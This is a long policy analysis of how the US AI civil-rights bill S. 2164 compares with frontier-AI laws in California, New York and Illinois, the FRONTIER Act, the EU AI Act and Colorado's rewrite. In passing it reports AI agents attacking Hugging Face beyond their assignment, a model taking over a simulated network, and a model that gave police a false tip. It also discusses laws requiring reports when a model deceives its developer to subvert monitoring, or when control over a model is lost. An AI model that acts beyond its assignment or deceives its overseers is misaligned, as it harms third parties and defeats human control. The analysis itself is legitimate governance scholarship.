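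The proposal was also late. President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 gave the FTC 90 days (Moriarty 2026), and the agency took 202. If it needs that long to propose a short statement that the president wants, two years may be too short for the rules in S. 2164.

The FTC has been more active on frontier safety. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that on 30 September the agency confirmed an investigation it had opened in the summer. Two weeks later, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) adds that each demand ran to more than 50 pages, that the FTC sought testimony from Anthropic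 executives on 26 October, and that the inquiry also covers METR. By early November, the FTC had announced no legal action.

The investigation shows that the FTC can demand records from frontier developers without S. 2164, but not yet that it can interpret them. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Reuters that reviews of the logs showed AI systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. METR, however, found that some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. This disagreement could decide a case, because the FTC could hold OpenAI responsible for its instructions if the agents followed them. If they didn't, the FTC would have to show that OpenAI took too few precautions against something it never requested.

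Ferguson also sits on the White House task force, and he attended the November meeting where officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability. So he may have to choose between an investigation his agency has started and a policy his colleagues prefer.

The FTC's structure should help it resist such pressure. The FTC Act provides for five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party, and lets the president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners without claiming any of those grounds. That September, the Supreme Court let him keep one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, out of office while it considered her case. The FTC had no Democratic commissioners when it approved the July proposal and the October pricing orders, both by votes of 2–0.

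Federal policy on disparate impact has changed just as quickly. In 2024, the FTC joined the Justice Department's statement on enforcing civil-rights law against automated systems, and a year later the president told agencies to give disparate impact low priority. S. 2164 would require companies to compare groups regardless of the president's view of the doctrine. But the FTC would decide how much detail to demand, which systems companies should assess first and whether to sue, so a hostile commission could weaken the law.

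The bill's long timetable makes this more likely. If Congress passed it in July 2027, the FTC's rules would be due in July 2029, six months after the next president takes office. Companies would then spend another two years preparing for rules that a new commission could rewrite. Congress could reduce the risk by putting the reporting deadlines and the definition of a new system in the statute.

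## What have lawmakers kept from this model in frontier-AI laws?

State legislatures have already set reporting deadlines for frontier developers in law. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it amended in March 2026, and Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The closest federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

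All four look somewhat like S. 2164. A company must assess a risk in writing, send the government a summary and publish part of what it found, or an attorney general can sue. But the borrowing that lawyers and lawmakers have documented is from one frontier law to another. New York's leaders used California's law as the framework for theirs, according to JD Supra, and the Illinois law closely tracks both, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

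In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some reported too little. The bill made publishing these frameworks compulsory for the largest companies. It may resemble S. 2164 simply because, in both cases, the company holds most of the information.

| | S. 2164 (bill) | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
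|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Use in decisions about jobs, loans, homes and the like | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties start above $500 million in yearly revenue | Close to California's | Close to California's | More than 10²⁶ operations; duties grow with revenue and AI spending |
| Harm covered | Likely harm to consumers, including gaps between groups | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
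| Who assesses | The company | The developer | The developer | The developer, with a yearly outside audit | The developer, an outside auditor and, for the largest, a licensed verifier |
| What the public sees | A short registry entry | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Safety framework and reports on models | The same, plus audit results | The same, plus redacted audits and verifiers' reports |
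| Incident deadline | None | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Not required | Yearly, from 2028 | Yearly, plus a verifier's report at least every six months for the largest |
| Maximum penalty | $53,088 per violation, counted daily if it continues | $1 million per violation | Civil fines, lower than first proposed | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $10 million per violation for defying an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model, $1 million for most other violations, both counted daily if they continue |
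| Enforcer | FTC and state attorneys general | State attorney general | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | State attorney general | US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in |

### A computing threshold instead of a list of uses

The frontier laws apply when a company trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, even without knowing how customers will use the model.

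In California, every company that trains such a model has some duties, but most of the duties apply only to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would classify developers by both revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer would have more than $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one would have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion.

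Suppose a start-up has spent $4 billion training the most capable model it can but has had only $20 million in sales. It is too small for most of California's duties. The FRONTIER Act would not treat it as a large developer either, because the test requires high revenue as well as high spending. The start-up would therefore not have to publish a safety framework, but it would still have to report incidents.

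Training compute is also only a rough measure of danger. If better methods let developers train equally capable models with a tenth of the compute, a fixed threshold would miss them. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. It would have to consider advances in efficiency, but these would usually be a reason to lower the compute threshold.

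### Disasters that are foreseeable but unlikely

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both cover a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. This wording suits rare disasters better than S. 2164's reference to "likely" harm. A $100 billion attack with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening isn't likely, but a developer that could foresee it would struggle to call the risk immaterial.

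But the harm must come from a single incident. If a model helped 1,000 criminals steal $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold.

The definitions also treat cyberattacks differently. California's list includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it includes cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a gang directed a model step by step to shut down a hospital's computers might fall outside the definition. The FRONTIER Act would largely fill this gap by adding cyber weapons to the list of weapons that a model might help someone develop.

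The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that the RAISE Act likewise covers catastrophic harm, whereas most other state AI laws and proposals concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception.

### Safety promises that a state can enforce

A large developer in California must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic abilities, decides whether to release a model and protects the model's weights. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. The public learns more from these disclosures than it would from the registry in S. 2164, which would not have to include test results. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity or public safety, but they must generally describe what they removed and why.

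SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to someone outside the company, but it also requires large developers to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer tells the state it has chosen another "reasonable schedule." Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have to agree to the change. Both measures cover the research agent that S. 2164 would miss.

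California lets each developer write most of its own safety rules in a framework, then holds the developer to them. A large developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million. It can change the framework at any time, but must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause development would therefore not have violated this rule if the company published the change and its justification by that deadline.

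The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027, those requirements would be due that December. Existing large developers would then have to publish frameworks by July 2028, about three years before companies might owe their first reports under S. 2164.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes New York Governor Kathy Hochul's memorandum on the original RAISE Act, in which she warned of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments brought the act closer to California's law and gave New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules.

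The FRONTIER Act would also create a federal register, but it would list companies instead of systems. A large developer would file its names, office addresses, main owners and contact people, and it could not develop or operate a frontier model without a current filing. The Commerce Department would publish a list of the developers that had filed, from which a rejected applicant would learn only which companies train the largest models.

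### Incidents that count without an injury

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's ordinary deadline is 72 hours (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois also allows 72 hours. Developers there must notify both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general (Illinois Senate Republicans, 2026).

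The definition of an incident probably matters more than the reporting deadline. In California, the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. The FRONTIER Act would remove that condition for both. If it had been in force in July 2026, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it had lost control of its agents. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so OpenAI could have argued that it never lost control of agents it could still shut down.

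Both texts include one kind of incident that requires no injury, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it doesn't count if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it. This exception is sensible because the developers that tested most thoroughly would otherwise have to file the most reports.

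The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would start only when a developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. This faster deadline would therefore not have shortened the 72 days that Anthropic took to notice its model's false tip to the police.

### Employees who report a danger

California relies partly on employees, not only on what companies choose to report. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing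 evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

The protection is narrow. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who came across a problem by chance would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. It also covers reports only to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not to outside evaluators. Two of the employees OpenAI fired in October believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with evaluators. Even if they are right, this part of SB 53 would not clearly have protected them.

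Other lawmakers have been less consistent. The final RAISE Act omits the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section, though it would let members of the public report incidents confidentially to the Commerce Department. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois strengthened the internal reporting channels that developers must provide.

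### Auditing compliance and judging adequacy

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the first state to make large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Latham & Watkins report that the audit duty starts a year later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit duty as a step from transparency to verification. Of the civil-rights bills, only the AI Civil Rights Act would ever require an independent audit.

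The Illinois auditor checks compliance rather than safety. If a developer promised to test each model for ten hours before release and did so, the auditor could truthfully report compliance. But GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed more than 15 hours to take over AISI's simulated network, so a ten-hour test could easily miss that capability.

The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly compliance audit too, and the auditor and developer could have no financial interest in each other. That rule might exclude a firm with ties like Accenture's to Anthropic, depending on what counts as a financial interest. Very large developers would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. At least every six months, the verifier would report its findings to the government and the developer at the same time.

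The verifier would consider a model good enough if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. S. 2164 has no comparable standard for how safe or fair a system must be. But the disparate-impact test in the AI Civil Rights Act is stricter in one respect, because a company with a good reason for using a model still loses if another model would serve the same purpose with less harm.

The FRONTIER Act's definition has no such step. Suppose a model would bring $500 billion in benefits but had a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The benefits would outweigh the expected loss of $100 billion. A $1 billion safeguard that cut the chance to 0.1% would reduce the expected loss by $90 billion, but the definition does not clearly require the developer to buy it. Nobody could calculate these numbers with much confidence, and a developer that was optimistic about its model's benefits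 could use its estimates to justify a great deal of risk.

If the verifier found a weakness, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about it. The verifier would then judge whether the plan was adequate. The bill itself does not require the developer to follow the verifier's advice, but the department's rules could require corrective action in some circumstances.

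Victims of a catastrophe generally couldn't sue a licensed verifier that had missed the danger unless they could prove willful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. The verifier's main risk would be losing its license. The department would have to revoke it if a model the verifier had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier had warned about the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

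### Who can make a developer stop

Neither S. 2164 nor SB 53 makes a company wait for government approval. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed a present or impending catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

A provisional order would normally last up to 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after finding that the danger still existed. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who violated one willfully could face up to ten years in prison. The bill would also bar all federal officials, including the president, from using any other procedure to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

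Like the civil-rights bill, the frontier laws rely on attorneys general to enforce them against ordinary violations. California and Illinois give this power to the attorney general alone. New York divides it between its attorney general and an office in the Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Polk. Under the FRONTIER Act, a state attorney general who had opted in could also sue, but a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put the state's case on hold. S. 2164 would not let the FTC put a state's case on hold.

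The FRONTIER Act would displace some state frontier-AI rules, but section 9 leaves states free to apply civil-rights law to companies that use AI. The retail chain could therefore face a state discrimination case over its choice of cashiers, even if only the federal government regulated the model's developer on catastrophic risks.

### One European statute with two tracks

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains both kinds of regulation. One kind covers listed high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants and judging whether someone can repay a loan, and imposes duties on the companies that supply or use AI for them. The retail chain's résumé tool would be high-risk whether it was a simple machine-learned scoring formula or the latest general-purpose model.

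Article 27 also makes some users assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. This is the closest European equivalent of S. 2164's impact assessment, but it applies to different companies. It covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. For example, a bank that scores loan applicants would need only the European assessment, while an ordinary retailer that ranks cashiers would need only the one in S. 2164.

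The other track covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The act presumes that a model has such risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Systemic risk can include widespread harm to fundamental rights, so a European regulator could ask about discrimination as well as cyberattacks. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover discrimination.

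The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The National Law Review reported that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other European safety laws already regulate.

Incident reporting is a weak point in the second track. The act requires developers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it defines a serious incident as a failure of an AI *system* that leads to certain harms, such as death, serious property damage or a breach of fundamental-rights law. A developer could dispute whether an unreleased research model was part of a system, or whether a break-in that exposed a little data caused serious enough harm. Bastians and Herbosch concluded that the act did cover the Hugging Face intrusion, but their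 warning about future incidents is reasonable, because a near-miss might not count.

### Colorado gives up impact assessments

Colorado dropped its requirement that employers and lenders assess discrimination while other states were requiring frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks in writing. Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI would have required companies to write impact assessments, run risk-management programmes and take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state moved the act's starting date from February to June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler, and the act also faced a challenge in federal court.

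On 27 April 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the 2024 act while litigation continued (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Legislators introduced a replacement four days later. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, all within nine days (Colorado General Assembly, 2026, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*). Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May, so the 2024 act never took effect.

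The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the impact assessments and risk-management programmes. It relies mainly on telling people about automated decisions and letting them object. Suppose the chain's résumé tool scores an older woman in Denver below 60 and nobody interviews her. From January 2027, the chain will have to notify applicants that it uses the tool. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it will have to explain in plain language what role the tool played and tell her how to ask for the tool's name, version and developer.

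She will also be able to correct factual errors in her data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the tool and must not simply default to its score. S. 2164 would guarantee her none of this. But Colorado's new act doesn't require the chain or its supplier to compare older women's pass rates with anyone else's, so she could get a second look at her own application without ever learning that the tool underrates women like her.

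The act keeps one useful part of the assessment model: the software company will have to give the chain a statement of the tool's intended uses, known harmful uses, limitations and categories of training data. This would make it harder for either company to blame the other for not disclosing something neither had checked, although the software company may protect trade secrets. The software company must also notify the chain of any material update, which the act defines as one likely to materially affect the tool's performance or intended use. S. 2164 could use a similar definition to decide when an updated system is new enough to need another report.

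The Colorado act exempts some of what S. 2164 covers. It exempts a recruiter's use of a chatbot solely to summarise résumés for her own review, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning. It also exempts general chatbots whose terms forbid consequential decisions. These exemptions respond to two problems with S. 2164, its coverage of simple spreadsheets and its treatment of general-purpose tools.

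The state attorney general will enforce the act but, according to the legislature's summary of the bill, must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. The act creates no new right for applicants to sue, but they can still bring discrimination cases under existing law, and the act sets rules for dividing fault between a tool's developer and its user. It also voids contracts that would make one company pay for another's discriminatory use of such a tool, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

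The public reasons for the change were mostly about cost and politics. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both acts, told CBS News (2026) that the first one was "pretty aggressive" and that he may have been slightly ahead of his time. Businesses had objected that its risk-management and assessment duties were too broad, according to Lathrop GPM, and a Trump administration order against state AI laws added to the uncertainty. Dean Ball, however, objected to the method itself, arguing that nobody can assess a use they haven't thought of yet. No company ever had to write an assessment under the 2024 act, so Colorado's experience can't show whether the assessments would have found discrimination.

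Civil-rights and consumer groups disagreed about the replacement. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) records that the ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition and the Colorado Technology Association testified for it. Consumer Reports and the Data & Society Research Institute wanted amendments, as did the state's Chamber of Commerce. The ACLU may have thought that notice and human review would help people more than company paperwork, or it may have preferred a weaker law to one that a court had just blocked. A pending legal challenge by xAI, which develops the Grok models, could delay even the weaker law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

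## Should Congress extend one statute or write two?

Congress could add frontier developers to S. 2164 or write a separate law for them. Other proposals don't fit neatly into either option. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would regulate the largest developers as companies, and Representative Sara Jacobs would let agencies write AI rules under the laws they already enforce.

### One statute for both kinds of harm

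A single product can both discriminate and do something dangerous. Suppose a developer's model ranks the retail chain's cashiers. In March the developer discovers that the model underrates older women, and in April that it sometimes logs in to accounts it has no permission to use. With two laws, the developer might report the first problem to the FTC and the second to the Commerce Department, and each agency might learn about only one of them. With one law and one registry, both findings would go into the same file. If developers also had to disclose which companies use their models, the FTC could use the same customer list to trace a biased ranking and to warn employers about a dangerous agent.

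Maarten Herbosch, who co-wrote the analysis of the EU's incident rules, objects in *Beyond the False Dichotomy* to treating present and future AI as separate subjects. He argues that rules written for future systems should also address the problems of current ones. Duties to keep records and share information can do both, because they help today's victims prove their cases and keep regulators informed as AI becomes more capable. He thinks these duties cost companies little compared with what they achieve.

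But Herbosch's own remedy, targeted rules that fill gaps in existing law, is narrower than a single statute. He criticises the EU's AI Act for adding a new regime without settling questions that existing law leaves open. For example, the act gives little guidance on how large a disparity between groups must be to count as discrimination. S. 2164 doesn't resolve that question either, and extending it to frontier models would not help.

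Record-keeping is also a weak reason to combine two laws. A restaurant and a nuclear power station both keep safety records, but they don't need the same statute. Two laws could share a registry, or at least use the same name for each model so that officials could match the reports.

### What happened when the White House combined them

The federal government has tried a combined framework for its own use of AI. In March 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-24-10 to federal agencies. Under the memo, a system was "rights-impacting" if an agency relied mainly on its output for decisions such as who gets a benefit, and "safety-impacting" if the agency relied on it for tasks such as running a dam or a power grid.

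For either kind of system, the agency had to write an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions, have someone outside the project review it, and monitor it in use. Even this combined framework needed separate requirements for civil rights. For rights-impacting systems, the agency also had to check for discrimination, notify people harmed by a decision, and generally offer a way to appeal.

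In their 2024 inventories, agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI and at first classed 227 as rights-impacting or safety-impacting. Most of the 227 received extensions to comply. In April 2025, before the extensions expired, OMB replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, so the original framework was never fully tested.

M-25-21 merged the two categories into one, "high-impact AI". It kept impact assessments, testing, monitoring and appeals, but dropped the separate list of anti-discrimination practices. The merger probably didn't cause the omission, since the administration was abandoning disparate impact everywhere. Still, the omission gives civil-rights groups some reason to fear that their half of a combined law would be cut first.

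Neither memorandum addresses frontier risks. Whether each one applies depends on how an agency uses a system, and both exclude national security systems. An agency that used a chatbot to draft letters would not have to find out whether the same model could help someone make a pathogen. A developer's unreleased research model would fall outside both memoranda because no agency would be using it. One set of practices could cover both a benefits decision and a dam because the agency knew what each system was for.

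### The amendments S. 2164 would need

Extending S. 2164 to frontier developers would require at least eight changes:

| Change | What the bill does now | What Congress would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| A second trigger | Section 2(7) covers companies that make critical decisions and their suppliers | Any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI |
| More systems | Section 3(b)(1)(A) applies only to systems linked to a critical decision | Every frontier model the company trains, whatever its use |
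| Harm to the public | Section 4(a)(9) covers "likely" harm to consumers | Foreseeable severe harm to anyone, including companies and governments |
| Training and internal deployment | Section 2(9) counts internal use as deployment, but not training | Duties that begin with training, and an assessment before employees use the model |
| Capability evaluation | Section 4(a)(4) tests how well a system does its job | Tests of what the model can do at its best, with enough time and good tools |
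| Incident reports | Companies report yearly and before a new deployment | Reports within 72 hours of a loss of control or a theft of weights, even if nobody is hurt |
| Outside audit | Independent auditing is only one example of consultation | A yearly audit by a firm with no other business with the developer |
| Power to halt | Section 9 lets the FTC act against violations of the bill | A way to suspend a model that poses an imminent danger, even if the developer has broken no rule |

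Lawmakers could easily draft most of these additions by copying from the FRONTIER Act or the state laws. The clauses that both halves would share are harder to draft. If Congress replaced "likely" in section 4(a)(9) with "foreseeable", the retail chain would have to waste time studying every improbable way its résumé tool might hurt someone. If Congress kept "likely" for the chain and wrote "foreseeable" for frontier developers, the statute would have two definitions of harm, even though shared definitions were supposed to be an advantage of having one statute.

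Section 4(a)(12) has the same problem, because it lets a company skip a task if the necessary technology doesn't exist yet. That is a fair excuse for an employer that can't measure an obscure kind of bias, but it shouldn't let a developer release a model that nobody knows how to test for a dangerous ability. Congress would need a separate rule for developers here too, and another for the timetable, since the bill gives companies up to four years before their first reports.

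The power to halt a model is the one least like anything in the civil-rights bill. The FRONTIER Act would give that power to the Secretary of Commerce. Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill that would make the power harder to use. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The department could ask only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

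Anthropic has an obvious interest in making its models hard to suspend. But a judge would also protect developers from an official who used the suspension power to punish a company he disliked. Neither bill gives the FTC that power. Adding it to S. 2164 would mean either training the FTC to judge emergencies or bringing in a second agency, and a second agency would remove much of the reason for having one statute.

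The amended bill would effectively be two laws, because the sections on critical decisions and the sections on frontier AI would each work as before if the other were deleted. The two halves would share a title, the FTC's staff, some penalties and perhaps a registry. Congress can pass two laws under one title, as the EU did with its two tracks, but very little of what frontier developers had to follow would come from the original S. 2164.

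### Two laws, and the risk of getting only one

In *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, policy writers Schonander and MacCarthy (June 2026) recommend two laws, a narrow one on frontier models and catastrophic risk and a broader one on algorithmic decisions and harm to consumers. For the first, they point to the draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan that became the FRONTIER Act. It would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year for testing, ten times its present budget. For the second, they point to the Algorithmic Accountability Act. They consider the bills complementary and want Congress to move both immediately.

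They worry about repeating what they see as a mistake of 1996, when Congress gave websites broad immunity for what their users post. That immunity helped build the modern internet, but they think it also let platforms spread disinformation and harm children's mental health. They want Congress to declare AI companies responsible for their products. They also prefer statutes to executive orders because a president can rescind an order at any time. M-24-10 supports their point, since it lasted about a year.

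Much of their case is that two laws limited to catastrophe and consumer harm could win support from both parties, as long as Congress leaves energy use and jobs for other bills. This is plausible for the frontier law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counts 11 co-sponsors of the FRONTIER Act from both parties. S. 2164, by contrast, has eight sponsors, all Democrats. If Congress combined the bills, a Republican willing to require audits of OpenAI would also have to vote for comparing hiring scores by race and sex.

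The same numbers show the danger of separating the two bills. Congress could pass the frontier law, declare that it had dealt with AI, and leave the civil-rights bill in committee for another two years. Schonander and MacCarthy's proposal does not tie one bill to the other. Supporters of S. 2164 might therefore prefer a combined bill, even if it made worse law, because the frontier provisions could help get their own provisions passed.

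Combining civil-rights rules and advanced AI rules in one statute is a reasonable tactic, but it could also keep both from passing. On the merits, two laws seem better because the shared clauses in a combined statute would keep needing exceptions.

### A law for the biggest spenders

Ball and Ramakrishnan would decide which developers to regulate by looking at the company rather than at its models or their uses. Their example rule would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to do so in the current one. Lawmakers could choose a different sum, or count only spending on computing.

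Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate frontier AI more like banking than like drugs, because they think a model's safety depends on the developer's monitoring, security and staff as well as on the model itself. Regulators supervise the bank because a failure inside it can make a safe account risky overnight. They can approve drugs one at a time, since a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

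They also think computing thresholds are out of date. In 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, even though it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Models of this type also do better when they have longer to work on a question, which a training threshold doesn't account for. Counting the operations is difficult too, because lawmakers would have to decide whether to include failed training runs, the computing used to create artificial training data, and any further learning a model might do after release.

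Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulating any model that turns out to be dangerous would encourage developers not to look for danger, much as S. 2164 might discourage suppliers from monitoring their users.

A spending rule would close one gap in the FRONTIER Act by covering a start-up that spent $4 billion but earns too little to count as a large developer. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's proposed framework would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue topped $500 million or its yearly research spending topped $1 billion.

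Spending is an imperfect measure too. A company that stole a rival's training method might build a dangerous model for $300 million and have no duties under the statute. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers would have to adjust the spending threshold, but expect them to do so less often than with a computing threshold, because companies change more slowly than models. Lawmakers would also need to combine the spending of related companies, or a developer could avoid the duties by dividing its research among subsidiaries.

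This doesn't settle what Congress should do about biased lending. Ball and Ramakrishnan explicitly leave out narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, and they don't claim that entity-based rules should be the only ones. Their proposal is best read as advice on how to write the frontier law. It would also fit fairly easily into S. 2164, because section 2(7) already bases coverage on a company's size.

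### Rules from the agencies that already exist

Jacobs's bill, H.R. 9125, builds on existing laws. It would let any agency that enforces a federal law write rules on uses of AI that are likely to "materially contribute" to violations of that law. Anyone who broke such a rule would face the same administrative or civil enforcement by the agency as someone who broke the law itself.

*Rep. Sara Jacobs Introduces Bill to Hold AI Accountable* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) gives the example of a tenant-screening tool that marks down applicants from mostly Black or Hispanic zip codes, even when their income and credit match those of approved applicants. That could violate the Fair Housing Act. Under the bill, the Department of Housing and Urban Development could require landlords or vendors to test such tools for discriminatory patterns before anyone uses them. The American Civil Liberties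 Union and the consumer group Public Citizen support the bill.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Sectoral AI Governance Act of 2026* (2026) would normally require an agency to ask the public whether a system is likely to contribute to violations at least 60 days before proposing a rule. The agency would consult NIST and two White House offices as appropriate, and would review the rule after three years and then at least every five years. Agencies could use the ordinary procedure for regulations even if they usually have to follow a slower one.

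This would fix a large omission in S. 2164, which doesn't cover banks. A banking regulator could write a rule for the bank with the 20-point gap in loan approvals if the gap violated a law the regulator enforces.

That condition is the bill's main weakness. The CFPB now reads the credit act as not recognising disparate impact, so in its view there would be no violation to prevent. S. 2164 would require a mortgage lender to compare groups regardless of how the CFPB reads the act. H.R. 9125 also permits agencies to write rules but does not require them to. An agency would have to explain in a public report every two years why it had written no rule for a problem it found, but this would not apply to problems it never looked for.

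Jacobs's bill might do more about rogue agents than S. 2164 would. Its definition covers systems that make or carry out "a decision", whether or not the decision is about somebody's job or home. The Justice Department enforces the federal law against breaking into other people's computers, so it could perhaps write a rule for agents like those that entered Hugging Face.

But such a rule could only regulate the "use" of a system. OpenAI's use of its agents in a test might qualify, but training a model probably would not. The rule would also need an existing federal law behind it, and it is hard to think of one that forbids a company from merely building a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

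Jacobs evidently doesn't think her bill is enough, because on 19 November she, the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy and the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer published an outline of a separate frontier AI law, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a law that would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

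She has also argued that ordinary discrimination still needs attention. In an interview with the newsletter *Objection*, she called fears of an AI catastrophe fair, but worried that focusing only on them ignores the harm AI is already doing. So the sponsor of the sectoral bill is, in effect, asking for two laws.

### Would a federal law override the states?

Many civil-rights and consumer groups care as much about which existing laws a frontier law would displace as about what it would add. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have displaced state laws on AI model development for three years. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that this provision drew immediate scrutiny from Public Citizen, the digital-rights group Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states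 warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the provision in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act is narrower. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" covering risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the bill would preserve generally applicable laws and state rules for companies that use AI. It also asks whether those exceptions would protect civil-rights law if courts read "developer" broadly.

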